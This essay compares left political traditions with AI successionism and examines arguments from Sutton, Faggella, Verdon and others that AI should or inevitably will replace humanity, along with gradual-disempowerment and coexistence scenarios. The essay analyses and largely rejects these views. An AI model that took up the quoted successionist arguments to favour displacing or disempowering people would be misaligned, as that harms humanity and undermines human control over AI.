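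Laboria Cuboniks reject calls to "slow down and scale back", which they say only a few people can do. They are criticising a left that retreats into small communities, though a successionist might take this as a reason not to stop AI. A diabetic in Lagos, for example, needs insulin from the global supply chains that a commune in the hills may manage without. Xenofeminists could halt a dangerous AI project without turning against technology, just as doctors can halt a dangerous drug trial without turning against medicine. Their instinct, though, would be to take the project over and redirect it, and they don't say what to do if there isn't time.

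Xenofeminists have a weaker case against peaceful replacement. The collective describes its universal as open to endless revision, so it might one day include machines with needs of their own. Including them would not require replacing humans. But a politics based on meeting every human's needs has an unwelcome result: it could be satisfied by human extinction, which would leave no human needs to meet. Xenofeminists can't object that it is natural for a species to continue, because they have given up appeals to nature.

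Hester begins with bodily autonomy, which includes the right not to have children, so she could not accept a government forcing women to give birth to save the species. But she also wants people who would like children to be able to have them safely and with support, so she would ask why births were falling. If couples in a machine-run economy were childless because they had no secure home or income, that would be an injustice, and she would demand a remedy. If they had everything they needed and still preferred not to have children, neither her principles nor the manifesto's would give her a reason to say they had chosen wrongly.

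## Would a successor built under capitalism be humanity's heir or capital's?

Unlike xenofeminists, some Marxists would have a reason to object even to a freely chosen decline, because they would also consider the purpose of the machines left behind. Companies are building AI to earn a return on investment. If their systems went on earning returns after the last human had died, it would be strange to call them our children, since they would mainly be continuing the companies' business.

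Successionists discuss how intelligent the successors would be, and sometimes whether they would be conscious, but seldom who would own what or what a successor would have to do to stay switched on. Marxists hold that these economic relations shape a society, and the relations might outlast the people who set them up.

### Money that makes more money

In the first volume of *Capital*, Marx calls capital an "automatic subject". He reaches this idea by comparing two uses of money. A weaver who sells linen to buy a Bible is finished once she has the Bible. A merchant who buys linen to sell at a profit ends up with money, which is what he started with, so however much he makes, he has as much reason to trade again as he did the first time.

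Competition puts the merchant under the same pressure as the mill owner of 1830, so capital accumulation seems to run itself. Marx's point is that owners serve this process while appearing to direct it, and he need not mean that money has a mind.

Because capital accumulation doesn't aim to satisfy anyone's needs, it might not require people at all, though so far every round has depended on somebody wanting the product. Steinhoff and Kjøsen point out that Kurzweil expects the Singularity to transform even death, yet still expects "business models" afterwards. They also mention Jens Schröter, a contributor to their journal issue, who thinks the phrase "automatic subject" captures something transhumanist that was always in capitalism.

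### From the seamstress's kitchen to the factory

Marx used the term *subsumption* for the way capital brings work under its control. Suppose a merchant begins to pay a seamstress by the day to sew shirts in her kitchen, and sells the shirts himself. He makes her work longer hours, but she sews the same way as before. This is *formal* subsumption. Later he puts twenty seamstresses in one room and has one of them sew only collars. Finally he installs sewing machines driven by an engine, and the seamstresses feed in cloth at the speed the engine sets. He has now redesigned the work itself, which is *real* subsumption, and their skill matters so little that he can easily replace them.

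In a passage of the *Grundrisse* reproduced in Cosmonaut's *Artificial Intelligence, Universal Machines, and Killing Bourgeois Dreams* (2023), Marx writes that once workers' operations have become mechanical enough, "a mechanism can step into their places". If that's right, machines displace people partly because employers first cut the work down to what a machine can do, and not simply because the machines are superior. For example, a chatbot can easily replace a call-centre worker who has to read from a script the employer wrote.

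This somewhat weakens the idea that the better mind wins, but doesn't explain every case. Nobody had reduced mathematical research to a script, for example, before AI companies began to automate it.

Ross (2021), in *Transhumanism As the Evolution of the Real Subsumption of Labour Under Capital*, extends the idea to the human body. He observes that a workable steam engine existed about 160 years before factory owners fully embraced machinery in the 1860s, and that they did so only when the state began to enforce limits on working hours. Workers had won a shorter day, so owners got more out of each hour. Ross fears that companies will exploit people's wish for a life without pain or death in a similar way. A company might sell them nanobots for their blood, or a place in a digital world, and then draw unpaid value from them all day. The grandchild in the transformation case, running on a company's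 computer, would never leave the workplace. Ross calls the end result "undead capital", in which nobody can tell worker from machine and the only purpose left is growth.

Ross admits that much of his argument is speculative. It also relies on the disputed view that people already work for companies when they watch advertisements. Having a pacemaker does not mean working for its manufacturer, so much would depend on the contract. But Ross also objects, drawing on Nietzsche, that a human being cannot be turned into data and remain human. If he is right, the grandchild would not be human even if she owned the computer.

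Ross doesn't want to limit the intelligence of machines. Even steam engines, he says, were sophisticated enough to reduce people to a means of making money. He recommends "good technological hygiene", which means keeping some distance from machines. A factory worker can do that by going home, but Ross concedes that other technologies are harder to keep at a distance.

Glenn Rikowski, a Marxist who writes about education, described the posthuman "as capitalist life-form" in a 2000 seminar paper. He published a heavily edited version in 2003, as he recounts in *Alien Life* (Rikowski, 2015). The phrase could apply to people as well as machines. Rikowski (2020) later wrote about education tied to producing labour-power, the capacity to work that people sell to employers. A student who chooses her courses by what employers will pay for is already shaping herself to suit capital.

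Successionists could use this against the Marxist objection, because if capital has shaped us too, we have no grounds to complain about the machines. But Rikowski contrasts working for the profit system with working for ourselves, and the student can feel the difference. She may hate the course and wish she had studied music, while a machine built only to earn money might have no such wish.

### A capitalism without human beings

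Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff applied these ideas to AI in *Inhuman Power* (2019). They argue that, on its present course, AI will either make humanity obsolete or turn people into transhumans who still work for wages, and that only communist revolution can prevent this. According to Non.copyriot's largely friendly review, *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, they define AI as the ability to make reasonable generalizations from limited data in a given time. Their warning therefore doesn't require machines that feel anything.

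In *The Rise of AI-Capitalism*, an interview with Justie from the year after the book came out, Dyer-Witheford explained how this might happen. He said technology companies have come to see the limits of human minds and bodies as an obstacle to growth. AI may become something every business depends on, as railways and electricity did. Most people would keep finding work for a long time, but it would be insecure and unskilled, directed by programs that even their developers don't fully understand. Truck drivers, for example, might ride along in convoys that drive themselves.

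Workers lose bargaining power first. Dyer-Witheford calls them "a labor force without force". Stiefenhofer (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without Marx in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, expecting AI labour to push wages towards zero and shift economic power to the owners of capital. Early capitalists drove people off the land and into factories. Dyer-Witheford imagines this in reverse, with capital gradually pushing its workers to the margins and then discarding them. He expects this to take centuries, longer than in the forecasts that cause trouble for Noonan.

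In this story, humans lose power first and may then be replaced. Dyer-Witheford explicitly opposes both outcomes. Land describes much the same release of capital from human beings, but welcomes it.

Dyer-Witheford doesn't rule out the left accelerationist hope of using AI to free people from work, but he says that what is accelerating now is capital's ability to do without workers. Steinhoff and Kjøsen, like Gordon, complain that left accelerationists skip over how capitalism is supposed to end, and they add that acceleration could simply deliver superintelligent business models. The criticism is strong because if socialists wait for companies to finish automating the economy before taking it over, the workers who were meant to do it will have lost the power to strike.

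Dyer-Witheford's answer is refusal, through strikes by gig workers, protests by technology workers and campaigns against surveillance. He thinks these could win enough room for people to govern AI collectively. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that only revolution would work. Many capitalist countries have banned human cloning without a revolution. A revolution is not enough either, since the Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons in 1972 and secretly went on making them.

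Some also doubt that capitalism could carry on without people. KINO!'s *All That Is Human Will Evaporate* discusses *Alien Capital*, a book that makes a similar case, and finds it premature to say that humanity has become redundant. Werner Bonefeld, quoted in Non.copyriot's *The Class Relation*, raises a deeper objection. He says that however independent capital looks, "it presupposes human social relations as its substance".

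Capital would still have human owners for some time. Mason, in *Artificial intelligence and the end of capitalism*, argues that long before any machine out-thinks us, the people who own digital technology will have more power over society than any dictator of the past 200 years. An AI-run investment fund could eventually replace these owners, but it is harder to say what could replace the workers, because in Marx's theory profit comes from labour.

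### What a robot adds to a shirt

Suppose a shirt workshop uses £300 of cloth and wears down its equipment by £100 each day. Marx says these costs pass into the value of the shirts unchanged. The seamstress works eight hours and adds £30 of new value each hour, or £240 in all. Her wage is £120, which is what it costs her to live. The owner keeps the other £120, which Marx calls surplus value.

The owner then replaces her with a robot that costs £60,000 and lasts 1,000 days. It passes on £60 of its cost to each day's shirts and adds nothing else. At first his rivals still employ seamstresses, so a day's shirts still sell for £640 and he makes £180 instead of £120. But when every workshop has robots, the price falls to £460, which is what the shirts cost to make.

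| One day's shirts | Seamstress | Robot the owner has bought | Android paid a wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloth and equipment | £400 | £400 | £400 |
| Cost of whoever or whatever sews | £120 | £60 | £60 |
| New value created | £240 | £0 | £240 |
| Total value | £640 | £460 | £640 |
| Surplus value | £120 | £0 | £180 |

Each owner has a reason to automate, but if they all did, they would all lose their profits. Nesbitt (2017), in *Marx After Marxism*, distinguishes this "posthuman" process, in which machines replace labour, from the older struggle between workers and capitalists over wages. He expects capitalism to collapse rather than outlive us, because it would run out of workers to profit from.

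Most economists reject the labour theory of value behind these figures. They would say that a fully automated workshop could still make a profit if, for example, robots were scarce. But anyone who accepts the theory and also predicts a capitalism without human beings has to explain what else would create value, and Kjøsen proposes that machines would.

### Could an android be a worker?

Marx defines labour-power as all the mental and physical capabilities a human being uses to produce anything useful. It becomes a commodity under two conditions. First, the worker must be legally free to sell it and must do so only for a limited time, since someone who sold it all at once would be a slave. Second, she must have nothing else to sell, because a seamstress with her own workshop would work for herself. The buyer profits only if the worker can produce more than it costs to keep her.

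Kjøsen argues that a machine could meet these conditions. Marx mentions human beings in the definition, but he had no other candidates. A loom can only weave, but a seamstress could learn to bake, and a general AI that could learn any trade would have the same kind of open-ended capacity. Today's agents would fail the test of freedom because companies own them. But an android that owned itself and had to pay for its own electricity and server time would have to find a job or be switched off. If it charged £60 a day and did a seamstress's work, its employer would make £180.

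Socialist Studies' *The Night Shift* counts Kjøsen as an ally of the orthodox view because he agrees that robots are "dead labour", the stored-up work of the people who built them. That description fits the robot in the middle column but not the android in the last column, because the android sells its own work.

In Cosmonaut's *Why Machines Don't Create Value* (2021), Ian Wright gives the orthodox reply that human beings have causal powers that machines lack, and argues that people who deny this serve the claims of capital. Marxists who base their theory on a list of human powers are taking a risk, because engineers keep building machines that have powers on the list. Cosmonaut's *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) objects that Marx never explained value this way, and that he mocked the idea that labour has a "supernatural creative power".

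If value isn't the effect of a special human power, it must come from how people's separate labours count in exchange. This makes it easier to explain why the robot adds no value, however clever it is, since it enters exchange only as something bought. It also makes Kjøsen's argument harder to resist, because an android that sells its labour does take part in exchange. One could reply that exchange has to be between human beings, as Bonefeld's remark suggests, but that claim needs its own argument.

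It is still odd that a change in the law would add £240 of value a day, since the robot and the android could be the same model, sewing identical stitches. Marx might not have minded, as he thought that no chemist would ever find value in a pearl, because value is a social property rather than a physical one.

But it is unclear how today's capitalism could become a capitalism without people. If only free workers create surplus value, such an economy would need machines that owned themselves. No company has a reason to free its machines, because a robot it owns does the same work as a free android and can't leave for a better job.

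### If the machine is exploited

The android is exploited in Marx's technical sense, because it adds £240 and receives £60. Whether anyone has wronged it depends on whether its situation matters to it, as the seamstress's does to her. If an android had needs and could suffer when they went unmet, a movement to end exploitation could not exclude it just because it was made of metal.

Human workers would also have selfish reasons to include androids in their unions. American unions that refused to admit Black workers gave employers workers they could pay less and use to break strikes. An android working for £60 a day would threaten the seamstress in the same way, so she would benefit if it were paid more.

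This argument supports coexistence, not succession. When unions admitted the workers they had excluded, existing members didn't have to give up their places. But a company, or the android itself, might make a thousand copies of it overnight. If each copy had a vote, they could outvote human beings within weeks, and the disempowerment case would come about through fair elections. People could limit copying, or give all the copies of one android a single vote. But it would be terrible for a government to limit how many children some families could have in order to protect other families' majority, and the android might see a limit on copying the same way. Kjøsen's argument helps explain why this could become a problem but doesn't offer a solution.

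An android like this might not be loyal to the system that made it. Marx said that capitalism produces its own gravediggers, meaning the working class, so he can't have thought that everything capital creates will always serve it. Workers turned against their employers because they had needs that their employers ignored. The machines with the best claim to be humanity's heirs would therefore be the ones with reasons to rebel, but companies would rather have machines that are only tools.

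### The same machine under democratic control

We can test how much of the objection is about ownership by imagining a world without capitalism. In 2090, AI belongs to the public everywhere, no country is racing another, and elected assemblies decide what researchers may build. After thirty years of debate, nine people in ten vote to build machines that will carry on civilization, and to have no more children. The machines will own everything in common. The verdicts that follow are inferred, except where stated.

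Several objections no longer apply. No small group of owners has made the decision for everyone else, and nobody has lost a livelihood or the power to strike. The machines don't have to compete to stay switched on. The grandchild who runs as software doesn't have to work for a company, which answers Ross's fear of endless unpaid labour. Dyer-Witheford would probably accept the transformation case too, since he says in the interview that human nature may change profoundly so long as capital doesn't dictate how.

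He should be less happy with handing over control, even by a vote. He wants people to govern AI collectively, and they would stop governing it once they could not reverse the decision. Replacement would also be an odd end to his revolution, which was supposed to save people from becoming obsolete.

Public ownership may not get rid of capital's influence. *The Vision of the New Society in Marx's Capital* argues that abolishing private property and unregulated markets is not enough if the relations of production stay the same, and finds this point in Marx's 1844 criticism of "crude communism". Soviet factories had no private owners, but managers whose targets were set in tonnes had a reason to make things heavier than anybody wanted. If the assemblies of 2090 told their machines to maximize output, the machines might become capital's heirs even without any capitalists, turning the planet into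 factories long after anyone was left to use the products.

Other objections apply to a publicly owned machine as much as to a private one. They include Noonan's argument from need, Ross's claim that people can't become data, and the point that succession would give nothing back to the seamstress.

A majority can fairly build a railway that a minority doesn't want, and perhaps it can build the machines, but it can't fairly decide that the people who voted no will have no children. Enforcing that decision would turn a peaceful decline into a violent one. If the assemblies respected the dissenters, some of them would raise families, as would some of their children. By 2200 a smaller human population would be living beside the machines, which would have succeeded humanity only if they had also taken over the decisions.

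## Which premises of AI successionism do left positions share?

Successionists seldom discuss who would own the machines, and many would probably be as content with publicly owned machines in 2090 as with a company's. They are more interested in what kind of being succeeds humanity, and in whether people have any right to prevent it.

### Page, Sutton, Faggella and Verdon

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, once accused Elon Musk of speciesism, which means giving a being's interests less weight just because of its species. The physicist Max Tegmark describes the argument in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Musk worried about what AI might do to humanity, and Page thought Musk was treating silicon-based life as inferior to carbon-based life. Page regarded digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution.

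Richard Sutton offers more of an argument. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable, for four reasons. Nobody governs humanity as a whole, so nobody can decide for everyone how the world should go. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works. They won't stop at human-level intelligence. And over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

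Sutton then suggests taking "the point of view of the universe" when deciding how to feel about this. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and now life is producing things it designs. Animals and plants can copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas a designer who understands a thing can change it. Sutton thinks we should be proud of starting this new stage. In his view, humanity's record so far is not very good, and we shouldn't feel entitled to the future because we were here first. But he adds that any change should be voluntary.

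He has been blunter about what might happen to people. He told Jacobin for *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that biological extinction is "not the point", since our understanding and consciousness could continue "without meat humans". Asked in the interview excerpted on Slashdot whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he began by saying that he didn't think there was anything "sacred about human DNA". Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, told Jacobin that people like Page and Sutton want to play dice with humanity's future and that he would make this a crime.

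Daniel Faggella wants people to work out what would count as a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes him describing a being that is "above man as man is above rodents". He values "potentia", which is roughly his word for the powers by which living things survive and keep developing new abilities. He thinks it is a fantasy that humans could stay in charge forever.

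Faggella also organizes events. *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) describes one in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, with about 100 guests. Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, May 2026) describes a later one, at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told that audience he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him brave and said this was probably "the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

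Guillaume Verdon, who writes as Beff Jezos, starts his argument for effective accelerationism from physics. In notes that *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes at length, he says that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture energy and use it up. He concludes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has become better at this, and that effective accelerationists should help the process along. The passage doesn't mention human beings, who count in the argument only as one arrangement of matter among others.

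### Five premises

Put together, these writers supply an argument with four premises about value and history and a fifth about what to do:

1. Moral value does not depend on being human.
2. AI successors could have more of it than we do.
3. A being with greater value has a claim to take our place.
4. Succession is inevitable.
5. We should therefore assist it, or at least not resist.

Few successionists rely on all of these premises. Page's complaint about speciesism supports only the first, Faggella relies on the second and third, and Sutton and Verdon rely on the fourth. The fifth has stronger and weaker versions. Samuel, quoted by Torres, defines successionists as people who think it wrong even to align AI with human values, whereas Sutton mostly asks people to think positively.

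The table sets these premises against the left's currents, plus Nick Land, though he is no longer on the left.

| | 1. Value doesn't depend on being human | 2. AI could have more | 3. More value gives a claim to our place | 4. Succession is inevitable | 5. We should help, or not resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marxist humanism | Can accept (inferred) | Doubts there is a common scale (inferred) | Rejects (inferred) | Rejects (inferred) | Rejects (stated by Noonan) |
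| Theoretical antihumanism | No view | No view | Rejects as politics, not as theory (inferred) | Rejects (inferred) | Rejects as politics, not as theory (inferred) |
| Critical posthumanism | Accepts (stated) | Rejects the ranking (inferred) | Rejects (inferred) | Rejects (inferred) | Rejects (inferred) |
| Land | Denies that humans are special, but makes no moral claim (commentator: Lê) | Cares about intelligence, not moral value (inferred) | Doesn't need it (inferred) | Accepts (stated) | Accepts (commentator: Lê) |
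| Inhumanism | Accepts (stated) | Leaves open (inferred) | Rejects (inferred) | Denies that anything follows from it (stated) | Rejects, unless reasoning machines get there fairly (inferred) |
| Xenofeminism | Can accept (inferred) | No view | Rejects (inferred) | Rejects appeals to nature (stated) | Rejects (inferred) |

### What most of them accept

No current in the table has to reject the first premise. Critical posthumanists have argued for something like it for decades, and Negarestani thinks that anything able to give and ask for reasons can count as "human". Xenofeminists describe their universal as open to revision, so they could extend it to machines. Marxist humanists need not reject the premise either. When Marx called man the highest being for man, he meant where people should look for their own standard, so a Marxist humanist could recognise a robot that got hungry and wore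 out as a being that mattered.

So Page's charge of speciesism doesn't apply to most of the left, and it proves less than he wanted. The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word in 1970 to object to experiments on animals, and the people who took it up wanted to protect more kinds of being from harm. Someone who accepts their criticism should stop harming other kinds of being, but needn't give up humanity's place to them.

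The second premise is harder to assess because "more" requires a scale. Noonan holds that what is good for a being depends on its own needs and powers. If he is right, a life can go well or badly for the creature living it, but it is much less clear what it would mean for an AI's life to contain more good than a fisherman's. Faggella proposes potentia as a scale, but it measures power. Nobody admires a virus for killing its hosts and evolving around every vaccine, though these abilities give it a good deal of potentia.

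Successionists have a good reply. Almost everyone would save a child from a fire before a mouse, and would say the child matters more. If there is a scale on which children rank above mice, it would be a strange coincidence if nothing could rank above us. A posthumanist who refuses to rank beings can avoid this conclusion, but then has to explain what is wrong with saving the mouse instead. One possible answer is that we save the child because she is one of us, not because she ranks higher. Samuel uses this answer, which brings back something close to humanism.

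### From "better" to "ours to take"

The left's currents disagree with the successionists about the third premise. If a hospital patient who needs a kidney is kinder, cleverer and happier than the man in the next bed, nobody thinks this gives her a claim to his, and it would make no difference if she were a thousand times cleverer.

The different currents of the left would all agree, though for different reasons. A Marxist humanist would say that emancipation is owed to the people who lost something. Negarestani would say that rational agents must not dominate one another, and that being better at reasoning does not exempt an agent from this rule. A xenofeminist would ask what the man needs. An Althusserian would have nothing to say as a theorist of history but, as a socialist, would side with the man.

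Land doesn't need the premise, because his case rests on what machines will be able to do. Lê writes, in a passage reproduced by Science and Culture Today, that the point of Land's philosophy is to confront us with death, beyond which none of our values will survive. If so, "greater moral value" won't survive either, and Land's philosophy offers little support to anyone who wants a *worthy* successor.

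A successionist could set aside claims and compare two futures. In two hundred years, everyone alive today will be dead. The world could then hold eight billion people or eight billion machines with richer lives. Neither group exists yet, so choosing one deprives no one in the other of anything. If the world of machines is better, the successionist can ask why we shouldn't aim for it. This argument is much stronger than the one about worthiness, because it doesn't require anyone to make a sacrifice for a worthier being.

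But people who exist now still have to choose between these futures. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, contains the natural objection that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring about the machines' future are force and trickery. Even someone who thinks the machines' world would be better can object to those methods. The objection holds unless people freely come to prefer the machines' future, and posthumanists, inhumanists and xenofeminists all find that peaceful case difficult.

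### A party for the eclipse

Marxists have more experience than most with the claim that history moves toward a particular outcome. In *Capital*, Marx wrote that capitalism produces its own negation as inexorably as a natural process, and many of his followers concluded that socialism was certain to come. In the 1890s, the German legal philosopher Rudolf Stammler asked why, in that case, they needed a party, since nobody founds a party to bring about an eclipse of the moon.

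The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov replied in 1898 that a revolution, unlike an eclipse, depends on what people do, so a socialist's own efforts may be one of the causes that make it inevitable. This is a fair answer, but if the outcome depends on what people do, they can ask whether they want to do it.

Successionists face the same choice. If Verdon is right that the laws of physics exponentially favour his future, it doesn't need a movement on social media, and if it does need one, other people can start a movement against it. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* also quotes an essay by Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who write that "the only real choice" is whether to hasten the technological revolution ourselves or wait for others to start it. This version of the argument is better because it concerns one company or country rather than the whole species. It may well be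 futile for a single company to stop alone, but that is a reason to stop together, if people can manage it.

Sutton's first reason for accepting AI succession is that people can't refuse it. He is right that no government speaks for humanity, but people don't need a world government to refuse a technology. In 1987, states that agreed on little else agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. That was far easier than restraining AI, because the chemicals had substitutes and nobody expected to control the world with them.

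His fourth reason, that the most intelligent beings end up with the power, does not describe human societies well. In July 1945, dozens of scientists on the atomic bomb project signed a petition asking the American president not to use the bomb on Japan unless he first offered terms. They were presumably among the cleverest people in the country, but other people owned the bomb and gave the orders. Sutton partly accepts this when he tells Patel that most of humanity has no influence over who controls the atom bombs. His claim is more convincing when the difference in intelligence is between species. Chimpanzees are stronger than we are, but they live where we let them. A superintelligence might have similar power over us, but only after people had built it and let it act. Until then, ownership and command would matter a great deal.

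Two other features of Sutton's view weaken the conclusion. He predicts succession by either AI or augmented humans, so the transformation case would prove him right even if no machine took over. He also wants the change to be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with its being inevitable, because people have little choice about something that will happen whatever they decide.

Sutton and the left agree on one point, that most people have never had much control over the future. An Althusserian would also accept this. Faggella's podcast episode with Sutton, *Richard Sutton*, is subtitled "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place". Sutton infers that we shouldn't be too attached to control, and advises people to concentrate on their own goals and families. Socialists have always taken the same fact as a reason to win some control for people who have none, for example through a union for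 cleaners who have no say in how their firm is run.

### Shared vocabulary

Kulveit argues that successionism will spread by recombining ideas that people already hold. Two of the ideas he lists are familiar from the left. One is collective guilt over what humanity has done to animals and the environment, which can lead people to think it would be fair for something else to take over. The other is the long effort to extend moral concern to more people and then to other species, which makes it easy to describe anyone who defends humanity as a bigot.

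Environmentalists and the animal movement are not to blame for this. MacCormack feels the guilt more strongly than anyone, but a successionist who borrows from her has to leave out the animals and forests she cares about.

The art movement called Futurism had followers on both the far right and the far left. Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who founded it in Italy in 1909, celebrated speed, machines and violence, and ten years later he helped write the Fascist manifesto. In Russia, the Futurist poet Vladimir Mayakovsky also loved machines, but he used his work to support the Bolshevik revolution. Marc Andreessen paraphrases Marinetti in his own manifesto, as Kulveit points out. This is a reason to read Andreessen carefully, but you can't tell what someone wants to do with machines from his enthusiasm for them or his links to Futurism.

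Sutton's preference for design over replication resembles xenofeminism, but Laboria Cuboniks want people to redesign things to meet human needs, whereas Sutton values the move to design as a stage in the history of the universe. His contrast between design and replication is also shaky when applied to AI. He says that we will understand the minds we design, but engineers train today's systems on vast amounts of data and only partly understand how they work, so in that respect the systems are more like children than he allows.

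Kulveit's main claim is that successionism relieves the psychological pain of thinking about AI. The pain is sharpest for people who build AI, because they want to see themselves as good but know the arguments that it may be disastrous. Others feel sad about becoming obsolete, or fear ending up on the wrong side of history. Marxists should find this explanation appealing, since they have long explained beliefs by the social position of the people who hold them.

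The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected, in a comment below the essay, that it is bad form to psychoanalyse your opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a very similar essay about people who fear AI. Both points are fair. They also apply to Marxists, who have a long history of asking whose interests an argument serves without saying what is wrong with it. Kulveit does list some counterarguments in an appendix. One is that we should be suspicious of claims to know the arc of history, because every genocidal ideology has made them. He counts communism among those ideologies, so a Marxist who uses this argument against successionists will first have to give up some of Marx's confidence about the course of history.

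### Valuable to us

Samuel thinks opponents of successionism need "a new humanism", because the old kind rested on the claim that humans are the summit of creation, which gives them no reply if something higher comes along. She draws on the British philosopher Bernard Williams for a defence that doesn't depend on humans being the best. On this view, it is enough that humanity is valuable to us, and it need not be valuable from the point of view of the universe.

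Williams argues in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published after his death in 2003, that the universe has no point of view, so human beings can be neither important nor unimportant to it. In his view, people who put human beings first are not mistaken about our importance to the universe, because they make no claim about it. He imagines benevolent and far-sighted aliens who conclude, on excellent evidence, that the world would be better if they took charge of us or got rid of us. If the aliens' argument persuaded some people to side with them, he thinks the right question for those people would be which side they were on.

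This is a direct answer to Sutton, who invites us to take the point of view that Williams says doesn't exist. It also explains why we may save the child before the mouse without accepting a scale on which other beings could rank above humans.

One objection is that a racist can say that white people are valuable "to us". Williams replied that racists rarely stop there. They claim that the people they despise are stupid or dangerous, which shows that they feel they need a reason, and the reasons they give are false. "She's a human being", by contrast, does work as a reason for pulling someone out of a river. Williams is right about how most people talk, but his reply would not refute an honest racist who had no interest in reasons.

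A Marxist humanist can make a better argument here. Noonan starts from shared need, which is a fact about how people live and not only about what they value. The seamstress depends on the people who make her shoes and bake her bread, whatever their race or country. However narrowly a racist defines "we", he depends on people outside that group for his food. A successionist with a low opinion of human beings depends on them too. Faggella, who has written on Twitter that it would be a poor ending for life on earth "if it's dumb apes forever", relies on other people to grow his food.

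Need also explains what we would lose. "Valuable to us" doesn't specify what about humanity matters, so it gives little guidance in the transformation case. Samuel's principle seems to let our feelings about the grandchild who runs as software decide whether she is still one of us. Noonan can instead ask whether she still needs anyone, and whether anyone still needs her.

Machines that met everyone's needs would remove shared need as a ground for defending humanity, just when the Marxist relied on it most. Samuel's ground would survive, because people could go on valuing one another when they no longer had to. But it depends on their continuing to do so, and most people in the room with Carson apparently didn't. A defence of humanity would be safer with both grounds, since people who no longer need humanity may still value it, and vice versa.

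### Could people live beside their successors?

In Williams's story, people still exist and can take sides, but Torres doubts that this would last. According to Torres, the dominant outlook in Silicon Valley is that humans should create or become a posthuman species and then let it replace humanity. Some people accept only the first step and hope that ordinary humans will live alongside the posthumans. Torres calls this the coexistence view and thinks it is hopelessly implausible, because ordinary humans would be of no use to the posthumans and would take up land and energy that the posthumans could use for purposes they thought better.

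Sam Altman seems to share Torres's assumption that two kinds of being with very different powers can't coexist. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes him as saying that any future without a merge between people and AI will have conflict, in which "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us". Altman concludes that we should merge, while Torres concludes that we should refuse to start. A merge would not solve the problem for people who were left out of it, and The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* says that billionaires and poor people obviously would not both get a place on the computers.

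If the argument is right, transformation could turn into replacement. Suppose the woman who takes the anti-ageing drugs has a brother who doesn't want them, and neither do his children and grandchildren. Nobody has done anything to them. But a century later the brother's descendants are slower, shorter-lived and poorer than their cousins, and the cousins could use the descendants' valley for a data centre.

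Torres's premise that the useless don't survive describes a market fairly well, but it is less true of societies in general. A retired miner is of no use to the coal company, but he still has a pension, partly because his daughter loves him and partly because he has a vote and once belonged to a union that could stop the trains. If the brother's family kept some power of that kind, they might keep the valley.

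They would need to keep it, though, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give reasons to doubt that they would. They argue that people influence economies and states both explicitly, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems have always needed people to take part in them and so have had to take some account of what people want. Both kinds of influence weaken as AI replaces human labour and thinking, even if no machine attacks anyone. So the miner's vote may have depended on the trains after all. This argument, though reached without Marx, is very close to Dyer-Witheford's "labor force without force".

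The remaining premise is affection. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the Marxist physicist J. D. Bernal imagined that some people would turn themselves into partly mechanical beings and move into space, while the rest stayed on earth. He thought the new beings would regard the old ones with a curious reverence. The earth might become a human zoo, so well managed that the people in it would never notice they were there for observation and experiment.

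Bernal's zoo shows that we can imagine coexistence and that Torres's conclusion is hasty. People go to some trouble to keep mountain gorillas alive, though the gorillas are not much use to us. But the gorillas have no say in how they are kept, and the humans in Bernal's zoo would be similarly disempowered, even if they were well cared for. A Marxist humanist taking up Torres's question should ask what power ordinary people would keep, as well as whether the posthumans would be kind.

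Torres also cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the danger of AI, who once wondered aloud whether human beings are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around. This is a different argument, that posthumans might have a moral reason to end humanity for our own good. It has the same gap as the third premise. A person's sadness is a reason to help them, but it doesn't give anyone else permission to decide that there should be no more lives like theirs.

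### Where AI safety researchers belong

Torres's list includes even Yudkowsky, who has spent most of his career trying to stop AI from killing everyone. Torres argues that Yudkowsky accepts succession but objects to the wrong successor. According to Torres, Yudkowsky and many who share his fears think that ideally the future would belong to digital beings living in vast computer simulations.

Torres calls such people "pro-extinctionists". The label is unfair to those who would let anyone remain human if they wanted to, even if Torres is right that this would not work out as they hope. Someone who supports a new motorway in the false belief that the village beside it will survive is mistaken about its fate, but does not want to destroy it.

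Many safety researchers accept the first of the five premises and regard the second as at least possible. They reject the third and fifth for the machines that companies are likely to build. On the fourth, they think uncontrolled replacement is likely if nobody prevents it, which is why they try to prevent it. Kulveit, for example, calls successionist ideologies false and dangerous, but he allows that a future humanity might want some kind of handover. He thinks we are very far from the limits of how wise people could become, individually and together, and that we should become wiser first. A handover after long reflection would be quite different from a "handover to moloch", where "moloch" is his circle's name for competition that nobody wanted and nobody can stop. He accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that *some* succession might one day be good, and then acting as if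 this showed that the one now on offer is good.

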